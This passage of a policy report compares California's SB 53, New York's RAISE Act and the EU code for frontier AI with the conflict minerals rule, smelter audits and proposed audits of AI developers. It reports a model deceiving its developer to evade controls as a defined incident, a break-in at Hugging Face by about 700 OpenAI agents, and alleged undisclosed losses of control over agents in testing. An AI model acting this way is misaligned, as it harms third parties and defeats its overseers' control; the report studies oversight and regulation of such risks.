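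A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Zhu points out that the act doesn't define "material modification". Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The list describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its site, so readers can't check the list against them.

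A large developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

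### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, but theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

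This definition did not cover the first prominent case, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category comes closest, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than honesty, but the state would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

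The act also forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach, so "illusion" is too strong. But an engineer who comes across a danger outside their own job may find it hard to tell which law applies, and may stay quiet for that reason alone.

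A large developer can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A false statement carries no penalty if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

These laws improve on the conflict minerals rule mainly by penalizing developers that violate their own frameworks. Under the minerals rule, a company may report a bad supplier and keep buying from it. But the penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate" testing is harder to violate than a commitment to a specific test. Developers that have both a compliance document and a more ambitious voluntary policy may also argue that only the compliance document is binding.

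### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the original with California's text.

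The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and model reports required in California and New York as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A regulator could use the words "in detail" to reject a vague framework.

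New York's law also creates such a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and lets the department write further rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. But the definition of an incident is the same as California's, so the shorter deadline would not have helped in the Hugging Face case. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay towards the office's costs. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

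### The European code

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, carries "systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, then reports on each model before release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also send the office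 every update to its framework. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code allows exceptions, for example if a developer can't find a suitable evaluator.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and show its compliance by other means.

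The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model, order safeguards or take the model off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. It does not appear to have fined any developer in the first four months. Developers send the AI Office their full documents in confidence, so if officials had pressed a company into changing something, outsiders could easily have missed it.

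### Enforcement in California

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it had classed as a high risk for cyberattacks, without the special safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied a breach and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's second complaint, made in September, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so.

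Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty. The first shows how hard it is to enforce a standard that the company wrote itself, because the company knows best what it meant. A court could still reject OpenAI's reading, but the act contains no definition for the court to rely on.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil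 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major developer has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports. The full response is in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

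The choice of law probably reflects the remedies available under each. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, whereas under the older laws the state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the total could be small or very large depending on how the court counts violations.

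If the figures of 80 and 27 are right, most of those incidents would have fallen outside SB 53's definition, because they happened in testing and are not known to have hurt anyone. The state learned the higher number by investigating. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and was also monitoring whether other AI companies complied with state law, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

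### Federal plans to override the states

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had already told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws, however, so they remain in place until Congress overrides them or a judge blocks them.

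Congress has considered at least two draft AI bills. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A much tougher Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would place a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

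Neither had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to leave the current mix of state laws in place for now, though it could lead to a federal standard. Replacing SB 53 with the Senate draft would probably improve safety, but a three-year suspension with weak federal duties would remove the only American law of this kind already in force, just as regulators begin to learn from it.

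Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going well beyond disclosure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his plan, developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could stop a dangerous training run, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could afford to comply with such rules more easily than a start-up. But, as Charnock and colleagues note, Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators whether or not its competitors do, which is some evidence that his proposal is sincere.

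### How the laws compare with the minerals rule

The American minerals rule reaches far more companies than the AI laws, but it asks less of them:

| | US minerals rule | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 1,017 filed in 2023 | No official list; probably about a dozen large developers | Same definition as California | Developers of models with systemic risk, from a lower threshold |
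| Who sets the standard | Outsiders, mainly the OECD | The developer, on ten required topics | The developer, but the regulator can add rules | The developer, within a detailed code or another method that satisfies the AI Act |
| What the company must disclose | Its inquiry into origin and, where required, its due diligence, smelters and countries | Framework, justified changes and a report on each model; incidents go to the state | As California, plus disclosure statements to the regulator | Full framework and model reports to the AI Office; the public may get summaries |
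| Who checks | The SEC, and an auditor in rare cases | The attorney general | An office in the financial regulator | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for many models |
| Cost of a false statement | Liability under securities law, including to shareholders | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The small number of AI developers makes oversight easier. One official could read every framework in California in a few weeks, whereas GAO has to sample the minerals filings. A regulator could also question each developer about its tests, which would be impractical with a thousand manufacturers.

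For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. A developer could treat California's fine as a minor cost, unless it committed many violations or feared the publicity. Under the minerals rule, shareholders can make a false statement more expensive, but Maciá found that investors did not punish companies for troubling supply chains, which suggests that this threat is often weak too.

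### Compelled speech

The First Amendment objection that struck down the minerals rule's product labels could also apply to AI laws. Courts are more lenient when a required disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial. SB 53 mostly meets that standard because it requires a company to describe its own policies and test results and does not prescribe a damaging label. A summary of "catastrophic risk" is easier to challenge because experts disagree about how likely such a risk is, and a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to take a side.

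The federal appeals court that covers California gave such arguments some support in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it ruled against requiring social media companies to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report whether their products might expose children to harmful material. Both laws pressed companies to give opinions about lawful speech. California should have a better case for SB 53, which concerns what a product can do, such as whether a model can break into a server.

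No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act on this ground. xAI sued over another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and argued partly that it compels speech. A federal judge declined to suspend that law in March 2026. Large developers have less reason to fight SB 53 because most of them published frameworks before they had to. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

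Someone could still challenge these laws, perhaps a company that wants to publish less. The minerals court wanted evidence that the label would materially reduce harm, and nobody has shown that publishing safety frameworks does. California could at least point to a real attack by AI agents, but it would need to explain how disclosure would have helped prevent it. The duty to follow a published framework should be easier to defend in court, because it governs what the company does.

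### Whether the filings tell readers anything

The minerals rule produced many reports that met the legal requirements without revealing where the metals came from. It is too early to know whether SB 53 will lead to similarly uninformative reports. GAO assesses the minerals filings as a group, but no study appears to have done this for the first year of SB 53 filings. California's emergency office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, and the summary will not name the companies. New York's office will not report until 2028.

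Just before the law took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the companies earned between 8 and 35 percent of the available points. The scores were low partly because the criteria were demanding, having come from industries with decades of practice. The study assessed the content of the documents, not the companies' behavior. Researchers could still use its scores as a baseline and score the same developers again to see whether legal force has made their frameworks more specific or more cautious.

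Readers may not learn much from the justifications that developers must give for revising their frameworks. In the revisions that Zhu studied, companies often described material changes vaguely or left them out. SB 53 would still allow this, because it requires a justification but not a list of changes. Zhu recommends requiring the list as well, which would take a developer very little work, since it already knows what it has edited.

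The model reports need a similar fix. A developer can satisfy SB 53 by summarising a test and stating that the risk was acceptable. A useful summary would give the threshold, the score, the margin between them and any disagreement among the evaluators. The EU's AI Office can ask for these details in private, and New York's regulator may be able to require them by rule. California's attorney general can investigate afterwards but has no power under SB 53 to make rules about what the reports contain.

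### Whether disclosure is a good place to start

Lawmakers can introduce disclosure requirements quickly. SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while companies filed the first minerals reports nearly four years after Congress passed the law. Lawmakers could pass SB 53 without settling which tests are reliable or how much risk is tolerable, and experts still disagree on both. A fixed technical standard written in 2025 might already be out of date.

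Developers also give up few secrets. They can redact sensitive passages, and their reports on incidents and internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Readers learn less as a result, but without this secrecy developers might write down less for the government, and attackers could learn where the safeguards are weak.

Later laws can build on the first one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw the law as a first step and that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York copied SB 53's definitions. Illinois added a yearly independent audit, according to the comparison of the three states in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

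The objection is that a first law may never be followed by a stricter one. SB 53 once required independent audits starting in 2030 and covered developers with revenue above $100 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Once a law passes, legislators can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can point to their filings when someone proposes a stricter law.

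The minerals rule gives this objection some weight. Its supporters could also have called it a first step, but after more than a decade it requires less than it did at the start, and hardly any company submits an audit. AI law has become stricter so far. Illinois added audits within about a year of SB 53, and the EU gained the power to fine developers. The Hugging Face break-in probably helped, because it gave lawmakers a specific failure to fix. The most urgent change needed is to SB 53's definition of an incident. If it covered any serious loss of control during testing, whether or not someone was hurt, California could learn how often this happens without a subpoena.

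## Audits of smelters and the tagging of minerals

Many smelters have undergone independent audits for more than a decade, whereas California and New York don't require such audits of AI developers. The main programme for smelters is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), run by the industry's Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). An auditor at a smelter in China can't see a mine in central Africa, so the audit depends on a second system, in which people near the mines put numbered tags on sacks of ore.

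### What the auditor inspects

The smelter is the last point at which anyone can trace the ore, and it is also roughly where the manufacturers' influence ends. *The Responsible Minerals Initiative* (Gabos, 2026), a presentation by one of RMI's managers, explains that manufacturers acting together can put pressure on smelters but have less and less influence over the traders and miners beyond them.

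At a tantalum smelter, the auditor walks through the plant, interviews managers, reads documents and follows a sample of purchases through the records. If some of the ore comes from a conflict area, the smelter has to show more due diligence. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence* lists traceability from the mine to export, checks on the companies that handled the ore, and assessments on the ground.

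The auditor also checks whether the smelter's stock adds up. The four conflict minerals have their own detailed standards, but the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Global Responsible Sourcing Due Diligence Standard for Mineral Supply Chains* (2021), which covers minerals in general, shows how the calculation works:

(Stock the records imply − stock actually there) ÷ total material processed × 100

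The difference between the stock a smelter should have left, according to its records, and the stock it actually holds should be within 10 percent of the amount it processed. Suppose a smelter processes 1,000 tonnes in a year. Its records imply that 60 tonnes should be left, but the warehouse holds 80. The surplus is 2 percent of the amount processed, so the smelter passes this check even though 20 tonnes have no recorded source. A much larger surplus could mean that the smelter was buying ore off the books. The calculation can't detect smuggled ore that arrived with false papers, because that ore is in the records. To catch it, the smelter is supposed to compare its deliveries with what each mining area could plausibly produce, and investigate if they are too high.

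According to *What is the cost of a RMAP audit?* by the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), smelters pay for their own audits, although RMI's members contribute to a fund that can cover the first one. An auditor paid by the smelter has a reason to be lenient. RMI reduces this problem by approving the audit firms and handling the scheduling, finance and quality control itself, according to its *RMI Assessments Introduction*. An audit is valid for one or three years.

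A smelter that passes joins RMI's public list of "conformant" smelters. One that fails receives free technical help and a plan for correcting the problems, and the auditor may return to check whether it followed the plan. RMI is a private association and can't fine anyone, so the main consequence of failing is lost business.

### What a certificate means

That cost seems real, because Baik and colleagues found that more companies bought from a smelter once it had a certificate. The audit gives smelters a commercial reason to meet the standard, which is what a check at a chokepoint is supposed to do.

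RMI says that its audit, like the one the OECD recommends, examines the smelter's systems and "is not a material validation assessment", so passing it does not establish that the smelter's ore is conflict-free. Buyers may think it does, and even Baik and colleagues describe the audits as determining whether a smelter's minerals come solely from conflict-free mines.

A company can cite a smelter's audit when questioned about smuggled minerals. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), by the campaign group Global Witness, found that a Chinese smelter it linked to smuggled ore had shipped to Samsung subsidiaries. Samsung replied that it had reviewed the matter and had no concerns, and referred to the smelter's RMI audit.

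### From the sack to the exporter

The best-known tagging programme is ITSCI, which the tin industry set up in 2010. It covers the 3T, but not gold, from the DRC and its neighbours. For coltan, the ore of tantalum, it works roughly as follows.

A miner brings a sack of ore to a state agent at or near the mine. The agent weighs it, seals it with a numbered tag, and records the tag number, the weight and the mine. A trader who cleans the ore or combines several sacks has to break the tags, so an agent attaches new ones and records which sacks went into the new lot. The exporter can then give the smelter tag numbers that trace the ore back to the mines. ITSCI, the programme that supplies the tags, compares each mine's output with what it could plausibly produce and reports suspicious "incidents" to its member companies.

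However, the tag identifies only the sack, not the ore inside, so anyone who obtains a spare tag can pass off Congolese coltan as Rwandan.

### How smuggled ore gets a tag

Four traders told Global Witness that they had sold smuggled Congolese coltan to Rwandan exporters in the ITSCI programme, and that it had received ITSCI tags. One smuggler said the exporter puts the tags on in Kigali, the Rwandan capital. Only officials of Rwanda's mining board are supposed to attach tags, but Global Witness found at least two cases in which buyers had done so themselves. Another smuggler said he could call the authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A third man said he received his tags at Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border, before the ore reached Rwanda. Traders also mix smuggled ore with ore from Rwandan mines.

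ITSCI (2026) denies that Rwandan officials have an unlimited supply of tags. It says it hands them out every two weeks, based on what each mine could plausibly produce. This limits the fraud but depends on good estimates. If ITSCI thinks a mine produces ten tonnes a month and the miners dig only six, the mine has enough spare tags for four tonnes of smuggled ore.

The ore itself could provide better evidence. German scientists developed a test called the analytical fingerprint, which identifies where 3T ore came from by its chemical composition. Rwanda has questioned the test's reliability and repeatedly refused to use it, according to an expert who spoke to Global Witness, so nobody has applied it for its intended purpose. Exporters already have their coltan analysed before selling it, and Global Witness saw one result with a tantalum content above 41 percent, much higher than is typical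 of Rwandan ore. Somebody should have asked about that result, though it doesn't prove smuggling. Without such tests, a minerals auditor is like an AI auditor who reads a developer's test reports but never tests the model.

### The dispute between RMI and ITSCI

In April 2022, Global Witness published *The ITSCI laundromat*, which accused the ITSCI programme of serious failures in the DRC and Rwanda and said that it appeared to launder conflict minerals. ITSCI denied that it had been used to launder massive volumes of minerals. Global Witness replied in *ITSCI unwilling to address failures of its due diligence scheme* (2022) that this response did not deal adequately with any of the problems.

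RMI took ITSCI off its list of approved tagging programmes on 31 October 2022, according to Bizcommunity's *Responsible Minerals Initiative cuts ITSCI from approved traceability list*. ITSCI (2022) suspected that RMI acted with its own application for EU recognition in mind. Smelters could still buy ITSCI-tagged ore, but they had to do more checks of their own to pass an RMAP audit.

RMI and ITSCI then negotiated over how ITSCI could return to the list. An independent assessment of ITSCI had included no site visits in the DRC, so RMI asked for three more visits within a year. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Status of ITSCI application for upstream recognition* (2023) reports that ITSCI had not agreed by December 2023. Later that month, ITSCI paused the process. In mid-2024 RMI said it would not consider a new application for at least a year, because of these gaps and because ITSCI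 had said little about how it was managing the growing conflict.

ITSCI argues that official recognition encourages companies to rely on the programme instead of making their own checks. Samsung's answer suggests that this worry is reasonable, but the worry doesn't explain why ITSCI would not agree to three site visits. According to ITSCI, RMI is now ending its recognition scheme. Since May 2026 a separate non-profit has run ITSCI, which may make it more independent of the tin industry.

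### The Rubaya mines

The system's hardest test began in April 2024, when M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda's army, captured the coltan mines near the Congolese town of Rubaya. The mines supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. ITSCI had stopped tagging there in December 2023, so no coltan mined at Rubaya after that could legitimately carry an ITSCI tag.

Coltan traders pay M23 a tax of $4 a kilo and get a receipt, which they show at roadblocks and at the border. The UN Group of Experts, which investigates armed groups in the DRC for the Security Council, estimated that M23 earned $800,000 a month from taxing coltan. It also estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024. Global Witness quotes the experts as calling this the "largest contamination of mineral supply chains" in the region in a decade. The two estimates are reasonably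 consistent, since a tax of $4 a kilo on 120 tonnes comes to $480,000 and M23 also taxes production at the mines.

ITSCI doubts the figure of 120 tonnes a month. At that rate, smugglers would have moved 960 tonnes in the last eight months of 2024, but the amount of ITSCI-tagged Rwandan coltan rose by only about 300 tonnes over the whole year. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 took the mines, so some of the new ore may have replaced older smuggled ore. Some may have left Rwanda without tags, since other countries reported importing more Rwandan coltan than Rwanda reported exporting. Both sides' figures could be roughly right, so the small rise in tagged coltan is poor evidence that the tagged ore was clean.

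Rwanda's coltan trade moved away from ITSCI in 2025. Other countries imported 3,264 tonnes of coltan from Rwanda that year, but only 2,038 tonnes had gone through the programme, 13 percent less than in 2024. In its response to the UN experts' final report of June 2026, ITSCI accepts that smuggling into Rwanda seems to have increased in 2025 and argues that the growth in exports must have come from outside its programme.

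Some exporters outside the ITSCI programme used to be in it. ITSCI has suspended six Rwandan exporters for failing to show that they had done proper due diligence. According to Global Witness, at least two suspended companies have worked with a rival programme, Better Mining, and a third was applying to join it. Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan and says it has not decided on the third company. It doesn't publish its members or the risks it finds, so outsiders can know less about an exporter after a suspension than before it. The exporter changes programmes and may keep the same suppliers, which is a form of displacement.

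In a press release published by allAfrica (2026), Global Witness said that M23 still held the mines in September 2026 and warned that demand from AI data centres could make the problem worse.

### Eight smelters that passed

Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of the coltan Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one is in Kazakhstan and one is in Thailand. All eight passed an RMAP audit in 2024 or 2025. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the time after M23 took Rubaya, and Global Witness concludes that at least four of the smelters had probably processed coltan from Rubaya. RMAP reports indicated that two smelters bought nothing from high-risk areas, although trade data showed that they had bought coltan from Rwanda.

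One likely reason is that an auditor looks at one smelter at a time. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce ten tonnes a month, and its owner sells eight tonnes to each of three smelters in one month. Each purchase seems plausible, but the owner has sold 24 tonnes, and at least 14 of them must have come from elsewhere. Neither the smelters nor their auditors usually know how much the others bought.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) rejects Global Witness's findings on coltan. In its *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026), it argues that isolated shipping records can't show where or when ore was mined, whereas its auditors review hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the smelter. RMI told Global Witness that at least one shipment had spent more than a year in a warehouse before reaching the smelter. An audit in 2025 could therefore have missed ore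 exported in 2024.

The delay is a good explanation if the ore had not arrived by the time of the audit. It is a poor one if the ore had arrived but dated from before M23's advance, because RMI's general standard treats Rwanda as high-risk whether or not M23 had advanced. RMI is right that shipping records are weak evidence about any particular sack, but they are useful for finding a mine that sells more than it can produce. RMI is considering whether to use wider trade data for this. It manages all the audits, so it could add up what each mine had sold to every smelter without publishing anyone's figures.

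ITSCI objects that Global Witness did not connect any specific shipment to the financing of the conflict. It also points out that it reported 184 incidents involving implausible volumes or misused tags in 2025, 44 of them high-risk. The strongest evidence against ITSCI comes from unnamed traders who admit to smuggling, and a court would want stronger evidence. Data on what each mine produced and sold would help settle the matter. Global Witness asked ITSCI for this data, but ITSCI refused, citing confidentiality, as the OECD's guidance allows.

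### Congo's complaints against Apple

In December 2024 the DRC's government filed criminal complaints against Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium, accusing the company of using minerals that smugglers had laundered through international supply chains. Apple disputed the claims and said it had told its suppliers earlier that year to have their smelters stop buying the four metals from the DRC and Rwanda. French prosecutors dropped their case for lack of evidence, while a Belgian judge took up the other complaint. Neither complaint appears to have led to a trial.

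Apple gave the instruction because it was concerned that industry certification could no longer provide the due diligence it required, according to a summary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). Apple had been one of the best-known supporters of responsible sourcing from conflict areas.

It is unclear how well the instruction works. Smelters usually mix ore from different countries, so Apple can only be sure of avoiding Congolese tantalum if a smelter stops buying it altogether. Apple did not tell Global Witness how it deals with this. Apple's report for 2023 listed Ulba, a smelter in Kazakhstan that has confirmed buying coltan from a Hong Kong trader later sanctioned by the United States for dealing in conflict minerals. Ulba denies that the ore had any connection with the conflict and says it stopped buying from the region in May 2024. Apple left the list of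 smelters out of its next report, which makes its new policy harder to check.

Ecofin Agency's *DRC/Rwanda* (2026) reports that the Global Witness investigation supports Congo's accusations. The investigation strengthens the claim that conflict coltan could have reached Apple's suppliers. But to convict Apple, prosecutors would also have to show that it was criminally responsible, which is much harder when the company can produce a certificate for each smelter.

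### Armed groups at the mines

Some evidence also supports tagging. UN and US officials report fewer armed groups at the 3T mines that these programmes monitor. The 2023 IPIS survey that GAO cites found interference at 35 percent of 3T sites, compared with 55 percent of gold sites, where such programmes are much rarer.

Tagging can't explain the whole difference. Gold is worth far more by weight and is easier to smuggle, so armed groups would probably prefer gold mines even without tagging. A programme may also choose mines that are already fairly safe. Interference at more than a third of 3T sites is still a lot after 13 years of tagging.

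The survey also counts every mine equally, so a small pit carries as much weight as Rubaya, one of the world's largest sources of tantalum, which M23 captured after the survey. A programme could keep armed groups away from most mines and still leave them the most profitable ones. Miners at small pits are still better off if they no longer have to pay a militia for access, so the tagging programmes may have helped many miners without cutting off the groups' largest source of income from coltan.

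### Who audits the auditors

According to Gabos, RMI puts a senior auditor on every team, reviews each report in three rounds, and runs a programme in which observers monitor auditors at work. These checks should catch a careless auditor, but they are less likely to catch a flaw in the method, such as examining each smelter separately, because the reviewers look at the same records as the auditors.

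Governments could provide an outside check on audits. The Dodd-Frank Act required the US Department of Commerce to assess the accuracy of the audits companies submit under the minerals rule, along with other due diligence. In 2016 GAO advised the department to plan how it would do this, but as of February 2023 it had not assessed the audits' accuracy. This omission matters more for smelters' audits than for companies' own reports, because very few companies submit an audit, while hundreds of manufacturers rely on the smelters' audits. No American agency checks whether the smelters' audits are accurate.

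The European Commission's decision to recognise RMAP leaves importers responsible for their own due diligence. RMI's standard holds a smelter responsible even if it relies on a tagging programme, and ITSCI says the same about the companies that use its tags. These statements are reasonable, but in practice the importer relies on the audit, the auditor relies partly on information from the tagging programme, and the programme relies on state agents in Rwanda. If an agent sells a tag, everyone further along the chain can still say they followed the procedure.

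Outsiders have suggested two kinds of reform. In April 2026 a group of civil society organisations asked RMI to require more transparency across its programmes (Human Rights Watch, *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re. Advancing Transparency*, 2026). Just Security's *Getting Critical Minerals Certification and Due Diligence Right In the DRC-Rwanda Accord* recommends that auditors examine particular purchases and ask why the company made them, instead of only checking that it has a procedure. RMAP auditors already sample transactions, but a smelter can have complete papers for a purchase that it had good reason to refuse. An auditor could ask, for example, why a smelter accepted coltan much richer than Rwandan mines normally produce.

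Stricter audits would work only if smelters could not avoid them, and tin smelters can already choose between two audits. RMI stopped using the audit criteria it had developed with the International Tin Association in January 2026 and now relies on its own standard, while the association still offers audits under the joint criteria. Competition could make audits cheaper or better, but it also lets a smelter that expects to fail one audit try the other.

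## Outside audits of AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of the smelter audit yet, but outsiders have begun to examine them. During 2026, small teams of assessors worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Illinois passed a law that will require yearly audits starting in 2028. The findings an audit can produce depend on the question the auditor sets out to answer.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, and to add safeguards if a model scores too high. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and added any required safeguards. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call this a compliance review. In an adequacy review, the auditor asks whether the test, the threshold and the safeguards are good enough to control the risk.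 An outsider can also test the model directly, without using the framework. OpenAI arranged such tests for GPT-5, in areas that included cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work.

Passing a compliance review doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer can fully comply with a lax framework. Failing one doesn't show that the model is harmful either, since a developer that skips a promised test may still have a harmless model. A smelter's audit is stricter than a compliance review in one respect, because the smelter didn't write the standard it has to meet.

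### How a compliance review would work

When Homewood and colleagues published their proposal in May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission compliance reviews. The reviewer could be an accounting firm, a law firm, a security company or an organisation that tests AI models, such as METR. For all but the most basic version of the review, they suggest pairing one of the four largest accounting firms, which presumably knows how to check procedures, with AI specialists who know what the procedures are for.

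Frameworks are often vague, so the reviewer can first turn them into a list of specific controls. A promise of regular testing, for example, might become a requirement to run a named test on every version before release and keep the results. The reviewer can then draw on several kinds of evidence. Organisation charts and published policies show that a safety committee exists, internal reports show how it is supposed to work, and interviews with staff can reveal whether it met before the last release. With access to code and monitoring systems, the reviewer can check whether a safeguard is running.

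In the most basic version, the company discloses only that a review took place. This would be nearly useless to the public, since the company could have failed the review. In the most thorough version, the company publishes a summary, privately gives the details to key outsiders, repeats the review every year and delays certain steps until it complies in the most important areas.

The main benefit is that developers would probably keep more of their promises. Research in other fields has found that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and some tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. An audit also gives the board a source of information other than the managers it supervises. Some developers judge acceptable risk partly by what rivals have released, so an audit showing that a rival is being careful could also reduce the pressure on them to cut corners.

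The most serious difficulty is security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers of AI developers are also attractive targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce the risk by logging which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive ones in a secure room. Reviews also take staff time, and employees may become more guarded about what they write down. A mistaken review can give everyone false reassurance.

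### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader audit that covers both compliance and adequacy. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. A company with terrible safeguards could still receive a high level if the audit was very thorough.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Scope | Rough cost |
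|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Can query several versions of a model and read some internal documents | Most of what the company says | One system, usually for a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Partial access to the workings of key models, decision records and staff | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months | $1 million or more |
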